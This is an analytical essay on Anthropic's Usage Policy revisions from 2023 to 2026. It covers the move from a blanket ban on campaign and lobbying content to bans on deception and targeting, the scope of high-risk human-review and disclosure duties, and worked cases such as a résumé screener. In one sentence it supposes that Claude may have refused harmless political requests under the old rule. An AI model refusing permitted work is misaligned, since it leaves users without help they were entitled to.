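# Anthropic's September 2025 Usage Policy: Political Content and the Scope of the High-Risk Rules

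## What the Usage Policy is and what was revised in September 2025

The *Usage Policy* is the set of binding rules on what people and businesses may do with the products of Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic also calls it the Acceptable Use Policy. It bans some uses for everyone, such as spreading malware or running networks of fake accounts, and allows others, such as medical advice or decisions about loans, only for users who add safeguards.

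Anthropic announced a revision of these rules on 15 August 2025, effective 15 September. The revision replaced a general ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower bans on deception, disruption and voter targeting (tailoring political messages to individuals based on their profiles or personal data). Anthropic also stated that the extra requirements for high-risk uses apply to outputs that reach consumers, not to dealings between businesses.

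### Whom the policy binds

The policy applies to more than Anthropic's direct customers. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), an article for the marketing news site PPC Land, compares the September 2025 wording with the current one. The 2025 rules covered "anyone who can submit inputs" to Anthropic's products, including through authorised resellers. The version in force since November 2026 lists these people: individuals who use apps such as Claude.ai, developers and businesses that build on the API (the interface through which other software sends requests to Claude), customers of cloud providers and resellers, and the end users of any product with Claude inside it. Someone who types a question into a bank's Claude-based assistant is therefore a "user" in Anthropic's sense.

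The rules are contractual terms, not law. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which include the Acceptable Use Policy, are a contract between the company and the individual, who accepts them by using the service. Businesses further down the supply chain encounter the same rules in other documents. For example, the information company Thomson Reuters has reproduced Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) as an exhibit to a contract. Carahsoft, which sells software to government buyers, requires its customers to cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information to support compliance, including information about who they are and how they use Claude.

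A user who breaks the policy can thus lose access to Claude, but the policy itself carries no fine or criminal penalty. Anthropic also forbids plenty of uses that are lawful in many places, such as erotic chat between adults and Claude. But it does treat illegal use as a breach of its policy, report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, and tell users to follow local law where it conflicts with the high-risk requirements or adds to them.

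The policy also places duties on users, while training shapes how Claude tends to answer. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) sets a standard for the model when it says Claude should answer political questions accurately and with balance, so a user who receives a lopsided answer has not broken the policy. Persuading Claude to fabricate a candidate's endorsement does break it, even if Claude complies.

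### Prohibitions, conditions and guidelines

Anthropic divides the current text into three parts. The longest, the Universal Usage Standards, contains prohibitions that apply to all users and all uses. It has 15 headings, ranging from weapons, child safety and surveillance to fraud, sexually explicit content and abuse of Anthropic's own platform. Adding a disclaimer or a human reviewer does not make a prohibited use acceptable, but some headings include exceptions. The rules on computer intrusion allow security testing with the system owner's permission, and the surveillance rules allow fraud screening that an account holder has agreed to.

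The High-Risk Use Case Requirements instead permit uses in areas such as law, medicine, credit and employment, subject to conditions. The main conditions are human-in-the-loop review, in which a qualified person checks an output before anyone delivers it or acts on it, and AI disclosure, which means telling the people affected that AI was involved.

The remaining part, the Additional Use Case Guidelines, applies whether or not a use is high-risk:

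- A chatbot or AI agent that communicates directly with outside users must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. The company running it need not name Claude.
- Organisations whose products let minors interact with Claude must follow further guidelines in a support article, as well as all applicable laws.
- People who build or deploy agents, meaning systems in which Claude acts through tools, browsers or connected software, are responsible for what those agents do.
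- Software in Anthropic's directories must comply with a separate directory policy.

One product can fall under all three parts. For example, a company that offers personal tax advice through a Claude chatbot may not use the chatbot to defraud anyone, must have a qualified person review the advice, and must tell customers that they are talking to an AI.

### How Anthropic handles a breach

Enforcement begins with detection by Anthropic's Safeguards Team. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* describes automated programs, called classifiers, that flag signs of a possible violation, and a threat intelligence team that investigates and disrupts coordinated abuse.

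Under the September 2025 text, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic could throttle (limit), suspend or terminate a user's access if it learned of a violation. It could also block or modify an output when the input broke the rules. For its election work in 2024, Anthropic also listed milder measures, such as changing prompts on Claude.ai and auditing how API customers were using the model, with account suspension for "some extreme cases". It also worked with Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud to detect election-related harms from people who used Claude through those platforms.

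Under the November 2026 version, Anthropic may act on a suspected violation, a lower threshold than before, so a user can lose access before the company has established that a violation occurred. Rijo points out that the same sentence in the policy adds two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access. The warning is a return to older practice, since Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) already provided for one, along with changes to a user's safety settings. Under the 2026 text, an automatic block does not by itself indicate a violation. Users with a legitimate need in certain sensitive fields can apply for adjusted safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program.

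### Five versions since 2023

Anthropic's version history lists five texts, which took effect on 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. The rules are somewhat older than the first of these, since Anthropic labels the September 2023 text "Version 1.4" in the copy that Thomson Reuters reproduced.

That 2023 text contained one list of prohibited uses for everybody, a second list for businesses only, and a short set of requirements for businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice. The present layout dates from June 2024, when Anthropic renamed the document. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* lists that year's main changes as a restructuring, a category of high-risk uses with additional requirements, and new rules on telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. The 6 June version, *Usage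 Policy* (2024), had 12 headings of universal prohibitions, and by Rijo's count the September 2025 version had 14.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications of existing rules, with new examples to reflect the longer and more independent work Claude now does. It also announces controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously, and a rule against abusive behaviour toward the company's models.

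### Exceptions for government customers

Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions in the Universal Usage Standards to the customer's public mission and legal authorities, if it judges that the contractual restrictions and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the potential harms. The clause is the same in the texts of 6 June 2024 and November 2026, so the 2025 revision did not introduce it.

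Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes an early use of it. The post was public by 26 June 2024, when a contributor to an investors' forum quoted it under the heading *Claude goes to War?* (2024). Anthropic had written exceptions that allowed carefully selected agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law authorised it. Its examples were work against human trafficking, the detection of secret sabotage or influence campaigns, and early warning of possible military activity. The bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design and use, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to those agencies. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's framework for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities.

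The ordinary policy still applies to most government buyers, as Carahsoft's terms show. But where Anthropic has negotiated an exception, the public text does not fully describe what the customer may do.

### The revision announced in August 2025

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) gave users a month's notice and four general reasons for the revision: user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and the company's enforcement priorities. Most of these match something specific in the announcement. Users had complained about the political rules, Anthropic had released agentic tools, and its March 2025 threat report had described malicious uses of Claude. Regulation is harder to match, since the announcement cites no law or regulator for any of the changes it lists.

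Three of the listed items concern neither politics nor high-risk uses. A new section on computer and network compromise bars users from discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities without authorisation, creating or distributing malware, and developing tools for denial-of-service attacks, among other things, as The Verge reported in *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*. Anthropic's help-centre article *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies the existing rules to agents, with examples of surveillance, harmful content, abuse at scale and unauthorised access to systems. Anthropic also reworded its law-enforcement rules, because the old exceptions for back-office and analytical tools sometimes made it hard to tell which uses it permitted.

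Much of the cybersecurity section that Anthropic presented as an addition was already in the policy. The June 2024 text prohibited unauthorised access to computer systems under its privacy heading and malware under its fraud heading. The older malware rule covered content "that can result in direct financial or psychological harm". The Verge's summary of the new section includes no such qualifier, so the ban probably became slightly broader. Anthropic described the agent guidance as a supplement that does not replace the policy, so it changed nothing formally.

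Anthropic said the update "does not change what is allowed or prohibited" for law enforcement. The June 2024 text banned every official law-enforcement application except back-office work and certain data analysis, such as locating missing persons. The current text instead bans particular practices, including predictive policing and decisions to investigate or arrest, together with any application that impairs liberty or human rights. The two versions can therefore treat familiar cases alike and still differ on a use that neither mentions. The restrictions still have some force. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relays a report that law-enforcement agencies felt stifled by them.

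The announcement was also incomplete. Anthropic called it a summary of "some of the changes", and it does not mention the new wording on weapons. The June 2024 text had a general prohibition on weapons, explosives and dangerous materials. The 2025 clause, reproduced in *Anthropic Usage Policy* by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, adds an express ban on developing high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, including modifications to evade detection or medical countermeasures. The general wording arguably covered all of these already, but the new clause leaves less to interpretation.

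Anthropic also called the high-risk change a clarification. It explained that businesses were using Claude more widely and that the requirements apply "specifically when models' outputs are consumer-facing". The 2024 wording on human review partly supports that description, but a business that had read the requirements more broadly would have seen the change as a loosening.

Political content was the only area where Anthropic openly said it was replacing one approach with another. It explained that it had prohibited all lobbying and campaign content because the effect of AI-generated material on democratic processes was unknown. It still regarded those risks as prominent, but users had reported that the blanket rule also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic now proposed to permit such work while banning misleading or invasive content.

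## From a ban on campaign content to bans on deception and targeting

### A rule for businesses becomes a rule for everyone

The ban on political content that Anthropic dropped in 2025 began as a rule for businesses. In its 2023 text, Anthropic listed "Political campaigning or lobbying" as one of seven prohibited business uses, alongside social scoring and decisions about parole. The entry covered targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums, and political advocacy or lobbying in general. It did not apply to a volunteer drafting a leaflet on a personal account. Separate prohibitions for all users covered disinformation campaigns and "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which usually means one group running accounts that pose as unconnected people.

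Anthropic soon described the rule more broadly than it had written it. In a February 2024 post, *Preparing for global elections in 2024*, the company said it did not allow "anyone" to use Claude for targeted political campaigns, although the entry then in force named only businesses.

In the post, Anthropic justified the ban as a precaution. Generative AI systems were "relatively new", and it expected 2024 to bring uses that even their developers had not foreseen. This argument rests on a lack of evidence, so it does not require anyone to show that a speech drafted with Claude does harm, and it should weaken as evidence comes in. Anthropic's two examples were candidates building chatbots that pretend to be them and targeted political campaigns. Both were narrower than the ban, and neither resembles an ordinary speech or leaflet.

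In June 2024 Anthropic moved the rule into the Universal Usage Standards and so extended it to individuals. The new section, "Do Not Create Political Campaigns or Interfere in Elections", had five items. Three dealt with smear campaigns built on false information, disruption of voting or counting, and false information about elections. The general ban was in the other two:

- promoting or advocating for a particular "candidate, party, issue or position", including asking for votes, money or public support for a political entity;
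- lobbying to influence the decisions of officials, legislators or regulators, including "direct communication with officials".

The literal wording of these two items covered much of everyday politics. Someone who writes a newspaper opinion article in favour of rent control is advocating a political position. A parent who writes to a state legislator about a school-funding bill with Claude's help is communicating directly with an official to influence a decision. Neither person works for a campaign or needs to say anything false.

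The sentence defining lobbying mentions direct communication, so the rule appears to cover even a single letter to a legislator. It could be read more narrowly, because the section's heading refers to political campaigns and most people would not call one letter lobbying. But in a note of 28 May 2024, Anthropic presented the new text as "greater clarity on the definitions" of lobbying and campaigning, so the wording was meant to settle what the terms covered. That October, Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) again summarised the rule as a ban on promoting "a specific candidate, party or issue". Anthropic probably did not pursue people who wrote to their legislators, but the policy made no exception for them.

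The extension to all users was easy to miss because Anthropic did not mention the political rules when it summarised that year's key changes for its users.

### The eight bans of September 2025

A section titled "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes or Engage in Targeted Campaign Activities" replaced the old ban and contained eight items.

| Banned from September 2025 | Compared with June 2024 |
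|---|---|
| Personalised vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data | Added as a separate ban |
| Artificial or deceptive political movements that misrepresent their source, scale or nature | Added to the political rules; a general ban on fake personas already existed |
| Automated messages to voters or officials at scale that conceal their artificial origin, and "systematic vote solicitation" that could undermine election integrity | Partly new; general rules already barred passing off Claude as a person, and the campaign ban covered asking for votes |
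| Political content designed to mislead voters, including synthetic media of political figures | Synthetic media added |
| False or misleading information in political and electoral contexts | Kept, and widened to include parties and policies |
| Lobbying or grassroots advocacy that uses false or fabricated information | Narrowed from a ban on all lobbying |
| Disruption of electoral or civic processes | Kept almost unchanged |
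| Suppressing turnout or discouraging participation through deception or intimidation | Kept, but limited to deception and intimidation |

Anthropic dropped its bans on promoting a candidate, party, issue or position and on honest lobbying. Users could now ask for votes and donations, or press a regulator to change a rule, as long as their material was truthful and broke none of the remaining bans. Anthropic also removed the item on smear campaigns, but the bans on false political information and the general misinformation rules still covered most of its content.

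The change to the turnout rule was smaller. The 2024 wording banned "discouraging participation in an election", which arguably covered an honest call to boycott a vote, although the sentence was mainly about false information. From 2025, a boycott call broke the rule only if it relied on deception or intimidation.

Anthropic's 2023 text already named targeted campaigns, and in October 2024 the company still listed "targeted political campaigns" among the prohibited uses. The political section of the June 2024 text had no separate item on them, but it hardly needed one while Anthropic prohibited all campaign content. Once Anthropic allowed campaign content, it needed a separate ban on targeting.

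The new ban was stricter than the old rule in one respect. The 2024 rule allowed a neutral reminder to vote, even one adapted to each recipient's record, because it promoted nobody. The 2025 wording may have prohibited the same reminder, because it was personalised, used individual data and concerned voting.

Other terms in the list were hard to apply. "Systematic vote solicitation" describes any canvassing operation that works through a list of households. The ban applied only where the solicitation "could undermine election integrity", but the item included no test for this. A campaign manager could not tell whether Anthropic was worried about the volume of messages, their automation or misconduct such as vote buying.

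The lobbying item had a similar problem. It covered materials with "demonstrably false claims about facts, data, or events", such as a wrong date for a vote in parliament. That wording seems to exclude disputed estimates, such as a forecast that a tax will eliminate 40,000 jobs, because nobody can demonstrate that the forecast is false when the lobbyist makes it. But people who relied on such estimates had little protection in practice, because the ban on false political information also covered "misleading" statements about policies, whether or not they were demonstrably false. A brief that quoted only the favourable half of a study could comply with the lobbying item and still break that broader ban.

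### Whether Anthropic's reasons support the 2025 change

When Anthropic lifted the ban, it did not claim that the risk had fallen. Its *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) put election-related activity at under 0.5% of overall use, rising to just over 1% shortly before the US vote. The August 2025 announcement cites no such figures. The 2024 figures were measured while the ban was in force, so they are a poor guide to how much election-related use to expect without it.

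The case for the change therefore rests on the legitimate work that the old rule had hindered. Political writing is the strongest example, since an opinion article clearly fell within the 2024 wording. Policy research and civic education are less clear cases, because a neutral comparison of two health bills or a lesson on how to register to vote advocates nothing. Anthropic did not say how the old rule had hindered this work. The rule may have covered some of it, such as a research paper that ended with a recommendation. Claude may also have refused harmless requests, or users may have stayed away to be safe.

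Anthropic could have solved these problems without admitting professional campaigns and lobbying firms. It could have exempted research, teaching and personal expression and kept the ban for organisations, as in 2023. It could also have limited campaigning by scale, as in OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which defines prohibited campaigning as "scaled campaign messaging". Anthropic went further than either option, and evidently intended to. When it tested its models in April 2026 on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests, it gave "creating campaign content" as an example of a legitimate request.

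A better argument for the wider change is that rules about purpose are hard to enforce. A think tank may write a paper on water prices as research, and a lobbyist may hand out the same paper a week later. Invented figures or a fabricated endorsement, however, are at least sometimes visible in the output itself.

That advantage is limited, because a ban on deception also depends on facts outside the conversation. No one reading a batch of fifty letters, for example, can tell from the text that one company will send them all under different names. The old ban also covered honest persuasion in very large volumes, which the new rules mostly don't restrict. Anthropic didn't argue that such persuasion is harmless. Its stated reasons support adding exceptions to the old ban better than they support replacing it.

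### Six cases under three texts

Six tasks show how the 2024, 2025 and 2026 texts differ in practice. A stump speech is the standard speech a candidate gives at campaign stops.

| Task | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump speech | Banned as promotion of a candidate | Allowed if not misleading | Allowed if not misleading |
| Honest lobbying brief | Banned as lobbying | Allowed | Allowed if the sponsor is not hidden |
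| Lobbying brief with invented figures | Banned as lobbying and as misinformation | Banned as lobbying with fabricated information | Banned as false political information |
| Campaign mail tailored to voter profiles | Banned as campaign content | Banned as targeting | Allowed if accurate, openly sponsored and based on properly obtained data |
| Undisclosed automated campaign calls | Banned as campaign content, and as impersonation if they pass for a person | Banned at scale | Banned at scale |
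| Nonprofit's neutral voter guide in several languages | Allowed | Allowed on a website; doubtful if the sender picks each voter's language from personal records | Allowed |

The two lobbying briefs show the change most clearly. In 2024 both were violations, whether or not their figures were accurate. Since 2025, a lobbyist has been allowed to use Claude for the brief with accurate figures but not for the one with inaccurate figures.

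A voter guide that recommended candidates would have broken the 2024 rule in any language. The item on automated calls applies only at scale, but under the 2026 text even a handful of calls would violate a general rule if they were meant to convince people they were talking to a human.

### Why Anthropic dropped the targeting ban in 2026

Anthropic announced the 2026 revision on 8 October, but it did not take effect until nine days after the US midterm elections, so the targeting ban stayed in the policy for the whole campaign. During that period, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found election-rule violations in about 0.002% of sampled conversations.

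As Rijo reported, the new text no longer contains the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Anthropic explained that the ban had blocked work such as multilingual voter information and notices about ballots needing correction. If a voter forgets to sign a postal ballot, an election office or volunteer group needs individual data to contact that voter. It also needs such data to send each household a leaflet in the language on its registration record.

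These examples show that the 2025 wording was too broad, but not that the whole ban had to be removed. Anthropic could have exempted practical help with voting and kept the ban on persuasion. A campaign may now use Claude to send a tenant one argument about housing and the tenant's landlord a different one, based on what the campaign knows about each of them. Anthropic itself said the 2025 restrictions were meant to stop invasive as well as misleading activity. Tailored mail can be invasive even when it is entirely true, and the need for multilingual leaflets does not address that objection.

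An exemption would have required Anthropic to make difficult decisions about what counted as help and what counted as campaigning. For example, a party that helps only its own supporters correct their ballots does the same work as an election office, but for partisan ends.

Anthropic still restricts how a campaign obtains and uses personal data. Users may not collect private information without permission, track people by monitoring their online activities or associations without consent, or infer political opinions from biometric data. A campaign would probably break these rules by having Claude follow individual voters on social media, but not by working from a lawfully obtained electoral roll.

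The policy also prohibits compiling personal profiles for sale or disclosure to third parties without the knowledge and agreement of the people described, but only when the profiles further a use that the policy prohibits. Tailored campaign mail is no longer such a use in itself, so a data broker who prepares profiles for it does not break this particular rule.

### Deception rules for politics and commerce

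The section on democratic processes shrank from eight items to five. The bans on disruption, voter suppression, false political information and concealed automated messages remain. The new policy drops the phrase "systematic vote solicitation" and the separate item on lobbying, which used a "demonstrably false" test. Invented figures in a lobbying brief now fall under the ban on false or misleading information about policies.

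The fifth item, on impersonation, is more specific than before. Under the 2025 wording, the test was whether content was "designed to deceive or mislead voters". Anthropic now bans content, accounts and systems that falsely appear to come from a real candidate, official, election authority, campaign or news outlet, including synthetic media "not disclosed as synthetic". This probably reverses the answer to one of the February 2024 examples, because a candidate who builds a chatbot in their own voice and clearly labels it as AI is not falsely claiming anyone's authority.

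Anthropic moved the rule on artificial political movements into a new section, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity". The company said it had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It had already prohibited this, but in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section applies whether the motive is political or commercial, so the same item prohibits a hotel's fake guest reviews and a ministry's fake grassroots supporters. It also covers people who build software for such campaigns or sell them as a service, even if they never publish a fake post themselves.

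The rule on sponsorship is probably the most important addition for lobbyists. The 2025 ban on hidden sources concerned political "movements", an awkward description of a single article that a mining company commissions and a professor signs. Under the new text, users may not misrepresent or intentionally conceal who sponsors content meant to influence public opinion, officials or "other decision-makers". This rule covers the company's article even if everything in it is accurate. An unpaid writer who uses a pseudonym has no sponsor to conceal, but would break the rule on fake personas by inventing several authors to make a view look popular.

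## Which high-risk uses need human review and disclosure

### Seven high-risk areas in June 2024

Anthropic's high-risk rules now permit some uses that it banned until June 2024. Its 2023 policy prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about a person's creditworthiness, job or housing. The June 2024 revision replaced that ban with conditions, mainly that a person review the decisions. This was a smaller change than it appears, because the ban had covered only automated decisions.

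Anthropic chose seven areas that it considered "vital to public welfare and social equity":

- **Legal:** interpreting the law, legal guidance, and decisions with legal implications.
- **Healthcare:** diagnosis, patient care and medical guidance, but not wellness advice on matters such as sleep or exercise.
- **Insurance:** underwriting, claims and coverage decisions.
- **Finance:** investment advice, loan approvals and judgements of creditworthiness.
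- **Employment and housing:** résumé screening, other hiring tools, and decisions about leases and home loans.
- **Academic testing, accreditation and admissions:** ranking prospective students, running language or professional exams, and certifying institutions.
- **Media:** generating journalistic content automatically and publishing it.

These descriptions were broad. The legal area, for instance, covered any product "related to" legal interpretation, which would include a search tool for law students. A product's area alone therefore did not determine what the user had to do.

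### How the two duties worked

Human-in-the-loop review was mandatory when a high-risk use met two further conditions. First, Claude was giving advice, a recommendation or a subjective decision that directly affected individuals. Second, the content or decision went to consumers or the general public, or was one of the "decisions made about an individual". In those cases, a qualified professional in the field had to review the output before the business delivered it or made it final. Otherwise, Anthropic only encouraged review.

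The phrase about individuals extended the duty to cases affecting people who never receive Claude's output. If a loan officer read Claude's assessment of an application, the officer's review was mandatory because the decision was about the applicant, even though the assessment stayed inside the bank.

This test was a poor fit for the media area. A football report written and published by software reaches the general public but involves no advice or decision, so human review was probably optional under the 2024 wording.

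The 2024 rules also required a business to tell its "customers or end users" that it was using Anthropic's services to help inform its decisions or recommendations. This duty extended to business customers, so a firm that used Claude to prepare credit analyses for a bank had to tell the bank. A job applicant is normally neither a customer nor an end user of the hiring company, so the rules entitled an applicant to human review of a rejection but not to be told about the AI.

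### What the 2025 clarification settled

In August 2025, Anthropic clarified that the human review and disclosure requirements apply only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. It attributed the clarification to the growth of enterprise use. The readings below rely on the announcement, which summarises the September 2025 clause without reproducing it. The list of high-risk areas seems to have changed little, since Rijo counts seven broad categories in the 2025 version too.

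Under the clarification, companies that supply other companies, such as the firm that prepares credit analyses for the bank, no longer had to tell those customers that they used Claude. This loosened the disclosure rule, because the 2024 duty had covered all customers. The human review rule changed less, since the 2024 text had already limited mandatory review to public-facing uses and decisions about individuals.

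The status of those decisions about individuals was less clear. "Consumer-facing" describes who receives an output, while the 2024 phrase described whom a decision concerns. The announcement neither repeated that phrase nor withdrew it. "Consumer" is also an awkward word for many of the people in the seven areas, such as an employee whose manager uses Claude to write a performance rating or a student whose exam Claude marks.

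Anthropic's reason, growing enterprise use, is a good one for clarifying whom the requirements cover, because more companies will ask. But more enterprise use also means more decisions about borrowers, patients and applicants, so it does not by itself favour a narrower rule.

### A résumé screener, a tax chatbot and a research memo

Suppose a software vendor builds a résumé screener on Claude and sells it to an employer. The employer's recruiters receive a ranked list of 400 applicants, interview the top 20 and reject the rest. Both the sale and the delivery of the list are between businesses, and the 380 rejected applicants never see the list.

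Under the 2024 text, rejecting a job applicant was a decision about an individual in a listed area, so a qualified professional had to review it. The 2025 announcement can be read two ways. The requirements may no longer apply, because the output goes from one business to another. Or the exemption may cover only the dealings between vendor and employer, in which case the employer must still review the rejections because they reach members of the public.

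The second reading is more plausible because Anthropic named employment as an example of a high-risk use in the same passage. Hiring software nearly always sends its output to an employer, so the first reading would exclude almost all employment uses. But a vendor's lawyer who had only the announcement could defend the first reading in good faith.

Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, a set of tools for hospitals, insurers and health companies, raises the same question. It can help with prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Claude compares the patient's records with the coverage rules and proposes a determination. Although this output goes to a business, the result affects the patient. Anthropic does at least assume, in its description of the product, that the insurer will review the proposal.

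A chatbot that gives the public personal tax advice is a much easier case. Anthropic's 2024 list did not mention tax, but it is hard to argue that advice on deductions involves neither financial decisions nor legal guidance. The output is also plainly consumer-facing, so both duties applied before and after the clarification. Review is demanding here because people expect a chatbot to answer in seconds. The company running the chatbot must either hold each piece of personal advice until a tax professional approves it or restrict the chatbot to general information.

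Human review was optional even in 2024 for a lawyer who used Claude to write an internal memo summarising recent rulings, because no consumer received the memo and nobody used it to decide anything about an individual. It was less clear whether disclosure was required, because the memo might later inform a recommendation to a client. The 2025 clarification removed most of that doubt for work that stays inside the firm.

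Lawyers could easily read the rules as broader than they are. In *Interesting Development in Legal AI Disclosure*, Judge Scott Schlegel wrote that using Claude "for legal work" required disclosure, human review and professional oversight. He did not distinguish client advice from internal research. Schlegel had argued against special court orders on AI disclosure, and he observed that AI companies were now setting such standards.

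### Whether existing professional duties are enough

The best argument for the narrower scope is that many business users are already accountable for their work. Spellbook, which sells AI software to lawyers, makes this point by citing the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI and creates no separate regime. Lawyers should not file unchecked citations, whether from a junior colleague or from Claude, and the same professional rule covers both cases, so an extra contractual duty to Anthropic adds little.

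Business customers can also test what they buy. Jay Madheswaran, chief executive of the legal AI company Eve, told Fortune (2026) that his company checks every model on more than 24 legal measures, including the accuracy of citations and whether quotations from cases have a source. Few members of the public could do similar testing. Requiring review at every step of a supply chain would also duplicate work, and a vendor that has never seen the job description is poorly placed to judge an applicant.

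These arguments work well for the law firm but poorly for the résumé screener. A lawyer owes professional duties to the client who relies on the advice, whereas a recruiter works for the employer, often without a revocable licence, and owes the applicant much less. The employer's tests may also miss what matters to the applicant. An employer that gets 20 good candidates will be satisfied with the software even if it wrongly rejected 50 others.

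The applicant is also unlikely to find the mistake. If Claude misreads a career break as a dismissal, the applicant could easily correct the error, but only the recruiter sees the ranked list. Discrimination law still binds the employer, but it is difficult to invoke for someone who does not know that software ranked the applications. It is therefore reasonable to exempt the vendor from duplicate review, but exempting the employer's decision would remove the safeguard where the affected person has the least other protection.

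### The 2026 rules and the affected individual

The 2026 text largely resolves this problem. The two duties no longer depend on whether an output is consumer-facing. They apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a "High-risk AI Recommendation" in one of 11 areas, nearly all of which involve advising a particular person or making a decision about them.

| Area in November 2026 | Examples | Where it was in June 2024 |
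|---|---|---|
| Legal | Advice on a person's rights; documents for them to sign or file | Legal |
| Medical | Diagnosis, treatment and medication, including for mental health | Healthcare |
| Finance | Personal advice on specific investments; personal tax advice and returns | Finance |
| Credit | Loan approvals, rates and limits; credit scores | Finance, with home loans under housing |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy, deciding a claim, cancelling cover | Insurance |
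| Housing | Ranking or refusing rental applications; eviction | Employment and housing |
| Employment | Screening, hiring, pay, shifts, performance reviews and dismissal | Employment and housing |
| Education and credentials | Admissions, decisive exams, findings of misconduct | Academic testing |
| Healthcare access | Waiting-list priority; eligibility for treatment | Partly under healthcare |
| Public benefits and services | Eligibility for benefits and their amount | No separate entry |
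| Legal status and adjudication | Asylum and immigration status; outcomes of civil cases | No separate entry |

The reviewer must now "meaningfully review" the recommendation and have the authority to change it, so clicking "approve" on a long list would not be enough. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and needs a licence only where the law requires one for the activity. An experienced recruiter can therefore qualify, which was unclear when Anthropic asked for a "qualified professional".

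Disclosure has changed more. Whoever receives the advice or is the subject of the decision must be clearly told that AI helped produce it, but the disclosure doesn't have to name Anthropic or Claude. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a guide for German product teams, relays Anthropic's position that the duties stay the same and that the policy now specifies when they apply. That understates the change, because the 2024 policy did not require disclosure to a rejected job applicant. Cornelißen adds that once a rule is explicit, a company's customers and its own lawyers can hold the company to it.

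The wording is less clear about people who consult Claude on their own affairs. The duties make more sense for users who pass advice on to somebody else, but "anyone", read literally, includes a person who asks Claude about a rash, who would then need a doctor to review the answer first. Anthropic is very unlikely to intend this, since it lets paying subscribers in the United States connect their health records so that Claude can explain their test results, and it designs Claude to add disclaimers and refer people to professionals.

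### What the 2026 rules leave out

Anthropic excludes work that is related to a high-risk recommendation but does not provide one. The main exclusions are:

- general information that Claude does not apply to a person's circumstances;
- help with understanding advice or a decision that a qualified person has already given;
- internal drafting, research and analysis that is not the final recommendation;
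- carrying out a decision that a person has made, or applying a fixed rule without judgement by the model;
- business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual.

Automated publishing is also no longer on the high-risk list, as Rijo reported. This fits the new approach, since most articles aren't used to make decisions about people. A publisher no longer has to treat an AI-written market report as high-risk, but false claims about a person and invented bylines still break the rules on disinformation.

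Where the law permits, Anthropic also waives prior human review for four kinds of wholly favourable decision: paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval or a reduced payment still needs review. The waiver covers only review, so the duty to tell the person about the AI apparently remains. Anthropic did not extend the waiver to loans, jobs or tenancies. That is probably sensible, because a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it, and choosing one applicant for a job or a flat usually means rejecting others.

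The 2026 text adds separate duties for hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone. These duties protect workers as well as consumers. A qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection, and limits on its speed or force must not depend on the model.

### The three cases under the 2026 text

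The high-risk rules still cover the tax chatbot, and they now list this kind of use by name. The chatbot may explain how a home office deduction works, but a qualified person must review its answer before it tells a particular customer to claim one.

The law firm's memo falls under the exclusion for internal research. If the lawyer turns it into advice for an individual client, the lawyer's review can satisfy the duty of human review, and the client must be told about the AI if the advice is based on Claude's recommendation. Neither duty applies if the client is a company, because a company is not an individual. Much of the 2025 exemption for dealings between businesses therefore remains, but it now depends on whom the advice or decision concerns.

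The résumé screener is clearly covered, because Anthropic lists screening, ranking and rejecting candidates. A qualified person must review the rejections before the employer acts on them, and the 380 rejected applicants must be told that AI was involved. The vendor and the employer are both "users" under the policy, and Anthropic does not specify which of them must do this. The employer knows the job and is in contact with the applicants, so a careful vendor would assign it both tasks in the sales contract.

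A vendor could still try to avoid the rule by having Claude only summarise each résumé, leaving the ranking to the recruiter, and arguing that the summaries are internal analysis. But a summary that omits an applicant's most relevant job can lead to the same rejection as a low rank, and the applicant would have no right under the policy to know that Claude wrote it.

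## How the changes were received and what the evidence shows

### Press coverage in 2025 and 2026

The press paid little attention to the two changes in 2025. The Verge compared the old and new texts, and its article *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* focused on cybersecurity and the weapons wording that Anthropic had left out of its summary. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* had the same focus. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* led with agents and hacking, and covered the two changes in one short paragraph.

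Neowin was slightly wrong to report that Anthropic had removed "blanket prohibitions on all political content", because Anthropic had always allowed neutral political content. Neowin also repeated Anthropic's statement about consumer-facing outputs without asking what it meant for people such as job applicants.

Substantive criticism of either change was scarce. A link to Anthropic's announcement earned two points on Hacker News, a forum where programmers vote on posts. The lack of criticism is weak evidence that the changes were right. People hindered by the campaign ban had no reason to object to its removal, and the applicants who might lose a human review seldom read an AI company's terms.

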